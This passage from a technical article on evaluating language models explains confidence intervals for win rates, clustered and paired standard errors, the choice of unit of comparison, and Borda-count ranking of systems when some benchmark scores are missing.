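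Their paper also defines δ inconsistently. The inequality before the formula limits the error probability to 1 − δ, which would make δ a coverage such as 0.95. With that value, the formula gives an interval of 0.553 to 0.567 for X and Y, which would have only about 25% coverage. The experiments set δ to 0.1 and 0.01, so δ is evidently an error rate.

The missing factor of two does little harm in practice because Hoeffding's bound is loose. For evenly matched systems with 500 comparisons, the published formula with δ = 0.05 has actual coverage of about 98.6%. It is reasonable to conclude from this evidence that X is better than Y. The binomial methods support that conclusion, but Hoeffding's inequality does not support it at the 95% level.

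### How ties change the intervals

In the earlier example of 25 wins, 15 losses and 60 ties, counting each tie as half a win gives p̂ = 0.55. Hoeffding's formula applies unchanged, because a score of ½ lies between 0 and 1. With n = 100, the interval is 0.414 to 0.686.

When ties count as half-wins, the Wald formula needs a different standard deviation. If t is the share of ties, the variance of a single score is p(1 − p) − t/4. Ties lower the variance because a score of ½ is never far from the average. Here it falls from 0.248 to 0.098. The usual Wald formula treats half-wins as ordinary wins and gives an interval of 0.452 to 0.648, which is much too wide. The corrected formula gives 0.489 to 0.611.

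The Wilson and exact intervals apply only to results with two outcomes. Chandrahas recommends the bootstrap for continuous scores, and it also works for ties, because each resample includes them as half-wins. Another option is to drop the ties and count 25 wins in 40, which gives a Wilson interval of 0.470 to 0.758 and an exact interval of 0.458 to 0.773. These are intervals for the chance of winning given that there is a winner, rather than for p. That chance is above 0.5 exactly when p is, so the intervals can still be used to judge which system is better, but their endpoints are not bounds on p.

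The beta distribution also allows only two outcomes. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) replaces it with a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns probabilities to any number of categories, each of which can have its own score. With a uniform prior over wins, ties and losses, the example's interval for p is about 0.49 to 0.61, close to the corrected Wald interval.

### Nine or ten wins out of ten

With 500 comparisons and a share near one half, five of the six methods agree to within 0.001 at each end. They disagree much more on small, one-sided results:

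| Method | 9 wins in 10 | 10 wins in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, cut off at 1 | 0.471 to 1 | 0.571 to 1 |
| Wald | 0.714 to 1.086 | 1 to 1 |
| Wilson | 0.596 to 0.982 | 0.722 to 1 |
| Exact | 0.555 to 0.997 | 0.692 to 1 |
| Paired bootstrap | 0.700 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Beta, uniform prior | 0.587 to 0.977 | 0.715 to 0.998 |

After nine wins in ten comparisons, the Wald interval includes probabilities above 1. After ten wins in ten, its estimated standard deviation is zero, so it shrinks to a single point and implies that the system can never lose. Yet a system with a true win probability of 0.75 would win ten in a row about 6% of the time. Cutting the interval off at 1 would remove the impossible values, but the interval after ten wins would still be a single point.

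Both problems occur in real evaluations. In the ICML position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) calculated intervals for models' accuracy on two small benchmarks. One has 20 questions on using software tools, and the other has 15 competition mathematics problems. On both, some Wald intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and others had zero width.

A bootstrap interval always stays between 0 and 1, but after ten wins out of ten it shrinks to the single point 1, because resampling a sample without losses never produces a loss. Anglin fixes this by adding an equal number of imaginary wins and losses to the sample before resampling. With one of each added, ten wins out of ten give an interval of 0.75 to 1.

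The beta interval does not have this fault, but in small samples it depends heavily on the prior. Suppose an evaluator expects the two systems to be close and chooses Beta(50, 50), which has the same effect as 100 earlier comparisons split evenly. With nine wins in ten, the interval is about 0.44 to 0.63, and the pair is undecided. With 280 wins in 500, the same prior gives about 0.51 to 0.59, so X is still ahead.

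### Coverage in simulations

Coverage can be measured in a simulation because the true value is known. Researchers were increasingly putting error bars based on the central limit theorem on language-model evaluations, including with the formulas that Miller recommends. In response, Bowyer and colleagues argued that these intervals work for thousands of questions but are usually much too narrow for small, specialised benchmarks. Examples at the time included MLE Bench, with 75 machine-learning competitions, and FrontierMath, with around 300 mathematics problems in 23 categories, some of which had fewer than three problems.

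The basic experiment drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1. For each rate, it generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Wilson and beta intervals were close to the intended coverage at every size, while the exact interval was wider than necessary.

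The 92.5% figure is an average over success rates from 0 to 1, and the problem is smaller for close contests. For two evenly matched systems with 100 comparisons and no ties, the Wald and Wilson intervals both have 94.3% coverage under the binomial distribution. With only ten comparisons, coverage is 89.1% for Wald and 97.9% for Wilson. The Wald interval is therefore adequate for a result like 280 wins out of 500, but a poor default for a table that also includes small samples and lopsided results.

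The largest failures occur with very small samples. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) evaluates computer-use agents, which evaluators typically run only three times per test configuration. In its simulations, based on real success rates, the Wald interval had 25% coverage, because three identical outcomes produce an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval had about 95% coverage, even with a single run.

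For a single success rate, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval or the beta interval with a uniform prior. They accept that the central limit theorem is sufficient when its assumptions hold, but argue that the alternatives are as easy to use, perform no worse on large samples and don't require the evaluator to judge whether a sample is large enough. They deliberately set no minimum sample size for the Wald interval. They argue for a uniform prior because it keeps the result from depending on strong earlier beliefs. When they simulated models that were mostly good or mostly bad, contrary to the uniform prior, the Bayesian intervals still generally had at least as much coverage as those based on the central limit theorem.

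They recommend a different Bayesian method for the difference in accuracy between two models that answer the same questions. It draws 10,000 combinations of the two models' accuracies and the correlation between their answers from a prior, weights each combination by how well it fits the data, and takes the interval from the weighted draws. In their simulations, the non-Bayesian methods' coverage was much too low on small samples of paired answers.

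Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, confirms the case against the Wald interval but prefers a different method for paired answers. Arawjo simulated samples of up to 100 items with success rates from 2% to 98%:

| Method | Average coverage | Lowest coverage in any condition |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 82.6% | 16.6% |
| Bootstrap | 82.5% | 16.6% |
| Wilson | 95.3% | 90.8% |
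| Exact | 97.6% | 95.0% |

These averages give a lot of weight to success rates near 0 and 1. In samples from real benchmark results, the Wald interval's average coverage was higher, at 90.6%. BCa, a refined bootstrap, did not improve coverage for right-or-wrong scores in Arawjo's simulations, where it averaged 82.4%, although *Spark-LLM-Eval* describes it as having better coverage than the ordinary bootstrap.

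Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items. For paired right-or-wrong answers, no version of the bootstrap reached 95% coverage in the synthetic data, even with 100 items. But the synthetic data included extremely one-sided contests, and the ordinary bootstrap reached 95.5% coverage in samples of 100 items from real benchmarks.

For paired answers, Arawjo recommends a formula by Bonett and Price, which adds one imaginary win and one imaginary loss. Let a = (wins + 1)/(n + 2) and b = (losses + 1)/(n + 2), where n includes the ties. The interval for the difference in accuracy is

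a − b ± 1.96 √((a + b − (a − b)²)/(n + 2)).

Halving each end of the interval for the win rate minus the loss rate, then adding 0.5, gives an interval for p, the win rate with each tie counted as half a win. For 25 wins, 15 losses and 60 ties, the interval for p is 0.487 to 0.611.

In the synthetic comparisons, the lowest coverage of the Bonett-Price interval was 91.7%, against 89.0% for Bowyer and colleagues' paired method. The Bonett-Price interval wrongly showed a difference between equal models 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.3% for the paired method. Both rates are well below 5%, so both methods are conservative, and the Bonett-Price interval is more so. It also detected fewer of the real differences, 20.4% against 24.4%.

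Arawjo also reports that the Bayesian paired method deteriorates beyond about 125 items. This probably happens because the method relies on random draws from the prior. As the data accumulate, fewer of the 10,000 combinations drawn fit them well, so the interval depends on only a handful of draws.

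## What counts as one independent comparison

Every interval for X and Y so far has used n = 500, which assumes that the 500 instances are independent. The evaluator could instead count the five tasks (n = 5) or the single prompt (n = 1). The *unit of comparison* is whatever the calculation treats as independently sampled, and the right choice depends on what the claim about X and Y should generalize to.

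| The claim extends to | Unit of comparison | Number available for X and Y |
|---|---|---|
| New answers to the same 500 instances | Repeated answer | 1 per instance |
| New instances of the same five tasks | Instance | 500 |
| New tasks | Task | 5 |
| New wordings of the prompt | Prompt | 1 |

Data with one answer per instance and one prompt contain no variation between answers to the same instance or between prompts, so they cannot be used to calculate an interval for the first or last claim.

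*The generalizability crisis*, a critique of statistical practice in psychology, argues that researchers often choose a unit that does not match their claims. They treat the people in an experiment as a sample from a population, but few do the same for the stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalize over those too. This mismatch can greatly increase the rate of false positives.

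*KinyaMed* (2026) describes an extreme case, an evaluation set whose 17,942 rows are all variations on nine sentences. Variations on one sentence share its vocabulary, syntax and label, so whatever a model has learned about that sentence affects all of them. An interval based on 17,942 rows would be very narrow, but it would not show how the score might change with nine other sentences.

The numerator and denominator of a rate can also use different units. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) discusses Anthropic's report that Claude 2 gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal in four cases out of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 responses. The four cases are prompts, but users receive responses, and the share of responses that were harmful cannot be calculated from the published numbers.

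### Clustered standard errors

Ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten questions about ten passages, because a system that misreads the passage may get all ten wrong. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, a technique from the social sciences, for grouped questions. Later work on language-model evaluation, including Wang's, builds on Miller's formulas.

A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of an average. Let s_ic be the score on instance i of cluster c, and s̄ the average over all n instances. If the instances are independent, the squared standard error is SE² = Var(s)/n. The clustered version adds a term:

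SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄).

The added term multiplies the deviations from the average for every pair of different instances in the same cluster, then sums the products. If scores within a cluster tend to be high or low together, most of these products are positive and the standard error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. If all scores within each cluster are identical, each cluster counts as one observation. The formula still requires the clusters to be independent of each other.

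Miller applied both formulas to the results of Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE (points) | Clustered SE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 questions, each in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

The *design effect* is the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For clusters of m instances it equals 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two scores from the same cluster. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size. On DROP the design effect is (1.34/0.44)², or about 9.3, so its 9,622 questions have an effective sample size of about 1,000.

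### Paired differences

Clustering usually widens an interval, while pairing usually narrows it. Let d_i be system A's score minus system B's score on instance i. The standard error of the average difference is

SE(paired) = √(Var(d)/n), where Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B).

An unpaired analysis leaves out the covariance between the two systems' scores, which is positive when both systems tend to score low on the same questions. In Miller's example, each system's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation of 0.5 between the systems. Pairing reduces the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9 per question.

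The paired standard error can also be calculated from published summaries, provided that they include the correlation r between the two systems' scores:

SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B).

The fictional models Galleon and Dreadnought each have a standard error of 0.7 points on the mathematics benchmark, and their scores have a correlation of 0.50. The standard error of the difference is therefore 0.7 points in a paired analysis, compared with 1.0 in an unpaired one.

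A win share is already a paired quantity, because each win, loss or tie depends on both systems' scores on the same instance. Let w_ic be 1 for a win, ½ for a tie and 0 for a loss. Miller's formula for paired differences in clusters then becomes

SE(clustered) = (1/n) √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (w_ic − p̂) )² ).

The inner sum is the number of wins in a cluster minus the number expected from p̂. At a share of 0.56, X should win 56 instances of each task, and its actual counts differ from that by +15, +8, −1, −8 and −14. The squares of these differences add up to 550, so the standard error is √550/500 = 0.047, compared with 0.022 in the calculation that treated the 500 instances as independent.

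### X and Y with the task as the unit

Even 0.047 is too small, because Miller's formula is designed for many clusters and there are only five here. With equal numbers of instances per task, it is simpler to treat the five shares (0.71, 0.64, 0.55, 0.48 and 0.42) as five observations:

1. Their average is 0.56.
2. The squared deviations from the average sum to 0.055. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of tasks, and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.117.
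3. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.052.
4. Five observations give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, so the multiplier comes from the t distribution with 4 degrees of freedom. It is 2.776 instead of 1.96.
5. The half-width is 2.776 × 0.052 = 0.146.

The 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.71. X and Y are now undecided, and the P value for equality is 0.32.

Miller's standard error with the usual multiplier of 1.96 would give an interval of 0.47 to 0.65. That interval also includes 0.5, but with five tasks and normally distributed shares, its coverage would be only about 85%. A bootstrap that resamples whole tasks has the same standard error of 0.047, so its interval would also be too narrow.

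The t interval assumes that shares on different tasks are roughly normally distributed, which nobody can check with five numbers. A sign test avoids this assumption by counting only which system leads on each task. But with five tasks, it can't find a significant difference between any two systems at the 0.05 level, because even if X led on all five, the two-sided P value would be 2 × 0.5⁵ = 0.0625.

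The task-level interval is more than three times as wide as the pooled one because X's advantage differs so much between tasks. If X had a win probability of 0.56 on every task, its shares of wins on the five tasks, with 100 instances each, would have a standard deviation of about 0.050, less than half the observed 0.117. In that case, the shares would vary as much as they did, or more, only about twice in 10,000 repetitions. An estimated 83% of the variance between the five shares reflects real differences between tasks, and the rest comes from having only 100 instances of each.

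The correlation between two comparisons from the same task is only about 0.046, but with 100 instances per task it produces a design effect of 1 + 99 × 0.046, or about 5.6. For a claim about new tasks, the 500 comparisons therefore carry about as much information as 90 independent ones.

Some evaluators already use the task as the unit. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) gave each model 15 tasks and five attempts at each. Its bootstrap resamples whole tasks, keeping each task's attempts together. The resulting intervals are typically about 1.5 times as wide as they would be if the attempts were treated as independent. For its regression results, the study uses the t distribution with 14 degrees of freedom.

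### What the pooled interval is for

The pooled interval of 0.516 to 0.604 applies only to these five tasks. It estimates the share X would win on average if both systems received many new instances of each. A company whose work consists of exactly these five tasks, in equal amounts, needs this interval rather than the wider one.

A calculation designed for this question keeps the five tasks fixed and counts only the sampling variation within each of them:

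SE² = (1/T²) Σ_t p̂_t (1 − p̂_t)/n_t,

where p̂_t is X's share on task t and n_t is the number of instances. It gives a standard error of 0.022 and an interval of 0.517 to 0.603, almost identical to the pooled one. The data therefore support the claim that X is better across these five tasks, but not the claim that X is better at tasks of this kind.

Pooling repeated answers to the same question is harder to defend. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent gave an interval about 2.05 times too narrow for claims about new problems, because it counted five runs on one problem as five problems. For claims about the same 99 problems, the interval was about 1.96 times too wide, because it counted differences in difficulty between problems as chance. When Zhou and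 colleagues resampled problems instead, the order of 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbours in the ranking was undecided.

### Answers, subjects and prompts on MMLU

The choice of unit matters even in a very large dataset. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, analysed the answers of 15 models to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The data cover 57 subjects, with 100 questions sampled from each, and every model answered every question under 100 different wordings of the prompt. That makes 570,000 answers per model. They compared each pair of models with paired t-tests, using three different units:

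| Unit | n | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 570,000 | All 15 models are distinguishable |
| Subject | 57 | Some neighbouring models are undecided, and three could be fourth |
| Prompt | 100 | Similar to single answers |

The average difference between any two models is the same in all three analyses, and only the standard error and degrees of freedom change. Neuhof and Benjamini consider the single-answer analysis too narrow for most purposes because it ignores the dependence between answers that share a subject, question or prompt, and does not support conclusions about new ones.

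The models' leads vary more between subjects than between prompts. The wider intervals could also have come from having fewer subjects than prompts, but Neuhof and Benjamini repeated the prompt analysis with 57 randomly chosen prompts and obtained consistent results.

Subject scores vary more than prompt scores partly because of what each score averages over. A model's score for one prompt is an average over 5,700 questions from all 57 subjects. Every prompt covers the same questions, so if a model is strong in law and weak in chemistry, that pattern affects all 100 prompt scores in much the same way and adds little to the variation between them. A subject score averages over 10,000 answers, which removes most of the chance variation but leaves the model's strength or weakness in that subject.

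The same comparison can also give different results in different subjects. In clinical knowledge, the 15 models fell into several distinct groups, whereas in virology almost all of them were indistinguishable. By Neuhof and Benjamini's criterion, 27 of the 57 subjects showed little or no difference between the models. Results still varied more across subjects than across prompts, even when the tests counted only leads of at least two percentage points.

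These results do not show that a single prompt is enough. The standard error for prompts is small partly because it describes an average over 100 of them; for one prompt it would be ten times as large. *GYROval* (2026) cites earlier work in which 15 of 25 benchmark tasks had at least one pair of paraphrased prompts whose model rankings were negatively correlated. An evaluator who tests two models with a single prompt can make a claim about that prompt but cannot measure how the result would change with another.

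### Data noise and prediction noise

Repeated answers are the cheapest way to add data, since they require no new questions. How much they help depends on the two types of noise that Wang distinguishes. For the difference between systems A and B on a question x, the total variance is

Var(A − B) = Var_x(E[A − B | x]) + E_x(Var[A − B | x]).

The first part is the data variance, which arises because A's expected lead differs from question to question. The second is the prediction variance, which arises because the systems can answer the same question differently each time. With n independent questions and K answers from each system to each question, the variance of the average difference is

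(data variance + prediction variance / K) / n.

Repeated answers therefore reduce only the prediction noise, while more questions reduce both parts. Some evaluators rerun a whole benchmark and measure the spread of the total scores, but that spread reflects only the prediction noise, however many times they rerun it.

Wang illustrates the possible gains with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, for two models with accuracies near 50%:

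| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest difference with P < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 6% | 11% |
| Unpaired, answers averaged | 4% | 8% |
| Paired | 4% | 8% |
| Paired, answers averaged | 1–2% | 2–4% |

Pairing removes the noise from question difficulty that the two models share, and averaging each model's answers to the same question reduces the noise from variation between answers. Using both gives the largest gain because each addresses only one source of noise.

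To find out whether HumanEval is typical, Wang used *all-pairs comparison*, which calculates the paired standard error for every pair of models on a benchmark. A leaderboard normally gives each model one error bar, but the uncertainty in the difference between two models' scores depends on both models. The standard error can be much smaller between two similar models than between either of them and a very different third model.

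The results cover more than 100,000 pairs. Among models of similar accuracy, the paired standard error was usually close to that of one model's accuracy alone, √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the accuracy and n is the number of questions. This gives readers a rough error bar for the difference between two models' scores when a developer has published only the scores.

Wang also found that prediction noise usually exceeded data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point and tested on SWE-bench Verified, the ratio was about a sixth. In such cases, averaging over many answers would let researchers detect differences several times smaller.

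The finding has exceptions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a sampling temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2. (Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words.) All of Wang's data come from benchmarks that mark answers for correctness. The analysis also does not correct for clusters, so the real data noise may be larger than Wang's estimates where questions come in related groups.

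Zhou and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their study, even unlimited repeat runs would narrow the interval for a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. About 80% of problems had the same outcome in all five runs, so there was little variation between runs to average out. Their temperature of 0.3 makes data noise a larger share of the total noise, but they also measured the score of one model rather than the difference between two.

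When two models' scores on the same problems are subtracted, the difficulty the models share cancels out, while the random variation in their answers adds up. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the median model's prediction variance was 0.34 times its data variance. For two such models, the ratio in the paired difference is 0.34/(1 − r), where r is the correlation between their chances of solving each problem. Prediction variance exceeds data variance once r is above 0.66. Sampling repeated answers to each problem can therefore add little to the precision of each score and still help considerably in comparing two similar models.

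Tasks with the same average score can also differ in how much of the variation comes from differences between questions and how much from inconsistent answers to the same question. NIST analysed two tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On the task about small tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the task about whether logical statements are valid, scores varied less from question to question, but the answers to each question were less consistent. Collecting repeated answers to each question would therefore narrow the confidence interval more on the logic task.

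Lowering the temperature cannot replace averaging over many answers to each question. Miller considers a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so the prediction variance disappears but the data variance rises to 1/4. The total is unchanged, and averaging can no longer reduce it. At the original temperature, averaging would bring it down towards 1/12.

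To compute a win share from repeated answers, the evaluator should compare single answers and then average the results, rather than average the scores first. Wang gives an example in which model A has a 60% chance of being right on every question and model B a 61% chance. If the evaluator first averages about 100,000 answers per question, B has the higher average on practically every question and its win share is close to 1. Comparing single answers and averaging the results gives B a win share of 0.505, the chance that B does better on one attempt, with ties counting half.

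Repeated answers from X and Y could help with a claim about the same five tasks, but would barely help with a claim about new tasks. Only about 17% of the variance between the five shares comes from the limited number of instances and answers. Removing that part entirely would narrow the task-level interval by about 9%, and the comparison would still be undecided if the estimate stayed at 0.56.

### Tasks chosen by hand

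An objection to the task-level interval is that nobody drew the five tasks at random. Benchmark designers choose tasks that are interesting, available or easy to score. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 7.0% of benchmarks relied entirely on random sampling, and 43.3% contained items that designers had written by hand. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a website and accept that treating these as a sample from a wider population is an idealization. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, specify a target population for each of the 14 benchmarks they analyse but warn that the released tasks need not be random samples from that population.

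One response is to limit the claim to the benchmark itself. Ye (2026) considers this appropriate for reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a fixed collection of items (*Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*).

Limiting the claim to these five tasks is honest, but the pooled interval is still not evidence about other tasks. Someone who concludes from the five that X is better at this kind of work is generalizing to new tasks, however the five were chosen. The objection that the tasks were not randomly sampled also applies to instances, which rarely are. Applied strictly, it would rule out both the pooled and task-level intervals, leaving only the fact that X won 280 of these 500 comparisons.

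The task-level interval is easier to defend if it is stated with its assumption, so that readers can judge whether the assumption is reasonable. If other tasks differ from these five about as much as the five differ from one another, X's average win probability over such tasks plausibly lies between 0.41 and 0.71. The assumption fails if the designers favoured tasks that suit X, because the estimate itself would then be biased, and no choice of unit would correct that bias.

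Selection by hand can also make the interval too wide. Designers who include one task from each major area may represent the field better than five tasks drawn at random would. And if a user has only six or seven tasks, five of them cover most of the user's work. The uncertainty from the choice of tasks shrinks as the tested tasks make up more of that work, and it disappears when they cover all of it.

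An evaluator who does not know which of these situations applies to the reader can report both intervals and state what each refers to. The interval is 0.52 to 0.60 for new instances of these five tasks and 0.41 to 0.71 for new tasks that vary as these do.

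## Comparing systems when some scores are missing

X and Y both answered every instance of every task, but published results are rarely so complete. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) collected public scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, which filled 7.6% of the table. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) collected developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks, which filled 10.3%. Scores are missing because some tests cost too much to run, some use private data, and developers choose which results to publish.

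One remedy is to delete every system or task with a missing score. *HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for search models, ranks only models with a score on every task in the selected range. This rule removes no data from its analysis, where all 55 models have scores on all 551 tasks, but it would remove a lot from most public tables. Zeng and Papailiopoulos merged near-duplicates and dropped the models and benchmarks with the fewest scores, yet more than three quarters of the remaining table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks was still empty.

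Another common remedy is to average whatever scores each system has. This favours systems that were scored on easier tasks. In one example from Himmi and colleagues, a system came third of six on its only task, yet had the highest average because scores on that task were high for every system.

### The Borda count

Himmi and colleagues work with ranks instead of scores. They build on *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022), which combined complete results with the Borda count. The evaluator ranks the systems on each task, with 1 as the best, and adds up each system's ranks. The system with the lowest total comes first. A system's rank on a task is one more than the number of systems that beat it, so the total is in effect a count of losses. With two systems, the Borda count gives the same order as counting wins.

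Colombo and colleagues use the Borda count to approximate the Kemeny consensus, the overall ranking with the fewest disagreements with the task rankings. A disagreement is a pair of systems that the overall ranking and a task's ranking put in opposite orders. Finding the Kemeny consensus is NP-hard in general, but the Borda count needs only addition, and its ranking has at most five times the minimum number of disagreements.

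When no scores are missing, ranking systems by Borda count instead of average score changes little at the top. Colombo and colleagues found that both methods ranked the same system first on GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, three collections of language-understanding tasks. Kendall's tau between the two rankings, which is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was between 0.82 and 0.92. A tau of 0.82 means the rankings agree on 91% of pairs.

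### Compatible rankings

The Borda count needs a rank for every system on every task. Himmi and colleagues fill the gaps as follows:

1. On each task, rank the systems that have scores. This is a *partial ranking*, because it leaves out the others.
2. Consider every complete ranking of all N systems that keeps the tested systems in their observed order. These are the *compatible rankings*, and each counts equally.
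3. For every pair of systems i and j, let M(i,j) be the share of compatible rankings that put i ahead of j.
4. Add up the matrices from all tasks.
5. Add up each column. The total for column j is the expected number of times that other systems finish ahead of j, so the system with the smallest total ranks first.

Suppose A beats B on a task and nobody has tested C. The compatible rankings are C-A-B, A-C-B and A-B-C. C is ahead of A in one of the three and ahead of B in two, so M(C,A) = 1/3 and M(C,B) = 2/3.

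Each entry of a task's matrix falls under one of three cases:

| Scores available on the task | M(i,j) |
|---|---|
| Both systems | 1 if i did better, 0 if j did better |
| Neither system | 0.5 |
| One system only | Share of compatible rankings with i ahead of j |

Himmi and colleagues print reversed matrix values for two tested systems, with 0 when system i did better and 1 when system j did. This contradicts their definition of the matrix and would reverse the final ranking if no scores were missing.

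With instance-level scores, the evaluator can apply the same steps to every instance and add up all the matrices. In this one-level method, a task with more instances has more influence. A two-level method first produces a ranking for each task and then combines those rankings with a second Borda count. It gives every task equal weight, but a narrow lead within a task counts as much as a wide one. Neither method lets users give extra weight to the tasks they care about. Himmi and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest a weighted Borda count as a possible solution.

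### Where an untested system lands

If k of the N systems have scores on a task, N!/k! rankings of all N systems are compatible with those scores. With 20 systems, ten of them scored, that is about 670 billion rankings. Himmi and colleagues avoid listing them by using a long summation formula, but a symmetry argument gives the same answer directly.

Take an untested system i and the k tested systems in their observed order. System i can go ahead of them all, between any two neighbours, or behind them all, which makes k + 1 places. Each place is equally likely, because the remaining untested systems can join the ranking in the same number of ways wherever i goes. Exactly r of these places are ahead of the r-th best tested system, which we can call j. Therefore

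M(i,j) = r/(k + 1).

For C in the example, k = 2, so the formula gives 1/3 against A and 2/3 against B, the same values as in the list. The total number of systems does not affect the result.

The long formula agrees after some corrections. It counts r from 0 instead of 1, and two of its components contain misprints. For example, the number of ways to interleave lists of lengths a and b should be (a + b)!/(a! b!), but the printed denominator is a! + b!. As printed, the formula finds two compatible rankings in the three-system example instead of three. The corrected version gives 1/3 and 2/3, and these values don't change when a fourth, untested system is added.

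The result also simplifies the rest of the method. A tested system with rank r is behind r − 1 tested systems and, on average, (N − k) × r/(k + 1) untested ones. Its expected rank among all N systems is therefore

r(N + 1)/(k + 1).

An untested system has an expected rank of (N + 1)/2, the middle rank. The one-level method on task scores is therefore equivalent to stretching the observed ranks over N places, giving every missing score the middle rank, and averaging the ranks.

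### An example with 18 missing scores

Himmi and colleagues illustrate the method with ten systems on the four parts of XTREME, after deleting 18 of the 40 scores. The last column here comes from the formula for the expected rank:

| System | Classification | Structured prediction | Question answering | Sentence retrieval | Mean of available scores | Average expected rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
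| M0 | 90.3 | – | 76.3 | 93.7 | 86.8 | 2.66 |
| M3 | 89.0 | 76.7 | 73.4 | 93.3 | 83.1 | 4.82 |
| M2 | 89.3 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 92.4 | 83.1 | 5.08 |
| M1 | 90.1 | – | 75.0 | – | 82.6 | 5.09 |
| M7 | – | – | – | 92.6 | 92.6 | 5.30 |
| M5 | – | – | – | – | – | 5.50 |
| M4 | 88.3 | – | – | – | 88.3 | 5.84 |
| M8 | – | 75.4 | – | – | 75.4 | 5.96 |
| M6 | 87.9 | 75.6 | – | 91.9 | 85.1 | 6.66 |
| M9 | 88.2 | 74.6 | – | 89.0 | 83.9 | 8.09 |

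M7, for instance, came third of six in retrieval, so its expected rank there is 3 × 11/7 = 4.71. Its three missing scores count as ranks of 5.5 each, and the average of the four ranks is 5.30. The order in the table matches the ranking that Himmi and colleagues published, except that theirs leaves out M6.

The mean of the available scores puts M7 first because its only score is in retrieval, where no system scored below 89. The method based on compatible rankings puts M0 first, which is easier to defend because M0 led on all three tasks it was scored on.

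Lower down, the middle rank produces odd results. M5 has no scores, yet it is sixth, ahead of four systems that have some. M8 is ahead of M6, although M6 did better on the only task with scores for both. Himmi and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not rank a system consistently if all its scores are missing. The example suggests that missing scores pull any system towards the middle, so a weak system with few scores can rank above a slightly stronger one with many.

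### How stable the rankings are

Himmi and colleagues tested the method on task-level scores from GLUE (105 systems), SuperGLUE (24), XTREME (15) and GEM (22), a text-generation benchmark where some scores are missing by design. They also assembled over 131 million instance-level scores from dialogue, image description, summarization, translation and data-to-text generation, compared with about 250,000 scores in earlier work on combining scores.

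In the main experiment, they deleted a random share of the scores, ranked the systems again, and used Kendall's tau to compare the new ranking with the same method's ranking on the full data. On task-level scores, compatible rankings beat the mean of the available scores by more than 10 points (0.10 in tau). According to the 2023 preprint by Himmi and colleagues, the gain was largest when 5% to 40% of scores were missing. For the instance-level data, they deleted all of a system's instances on a task together, as happens when nobody runs the system on that task. The one-level and two-level methods were again more stable than the mean.

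Ranks, like win probabilities, do not depend on a metric's scale. When Himmi and colleagues multiplied all the scores on some simulated tasks by a constant, only the rankings from the mean got worse as the constant grew. On translation data, rankings that filled each missing score with a mean or median were just as vulnerable to rescaling.

The choice of method often decides which system comes first:

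| Data | Kendall's tau between compatible rankings and the mean | Same top system |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 0.17 | 10% |
| SuperGLUE | 0.33 | 20% |
| XTREME | 0.26 | 19% |
| GEM | 0.36 | 52% |
| Instance-level data (one-level method) | 0.20 | 21% |

For the task-level data, the published caption defines the percentages as how often the top systems are the same, but the text defines them as how often they differ. The caption is more plausible, because the text's definition would mean that two methods agree on the winner 90% of the time, which is unlikely with 105 systems and a tau of only 0.17. The percentages are averages over many levels of missing data, so they do not apply to a table with only a few gaps. Colombo and colleagues found that ranks and means agreed on the top system for three of these benchmarks when the tables were complete, so most of the disagreement probably comes from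 how the methods treat the gaps.

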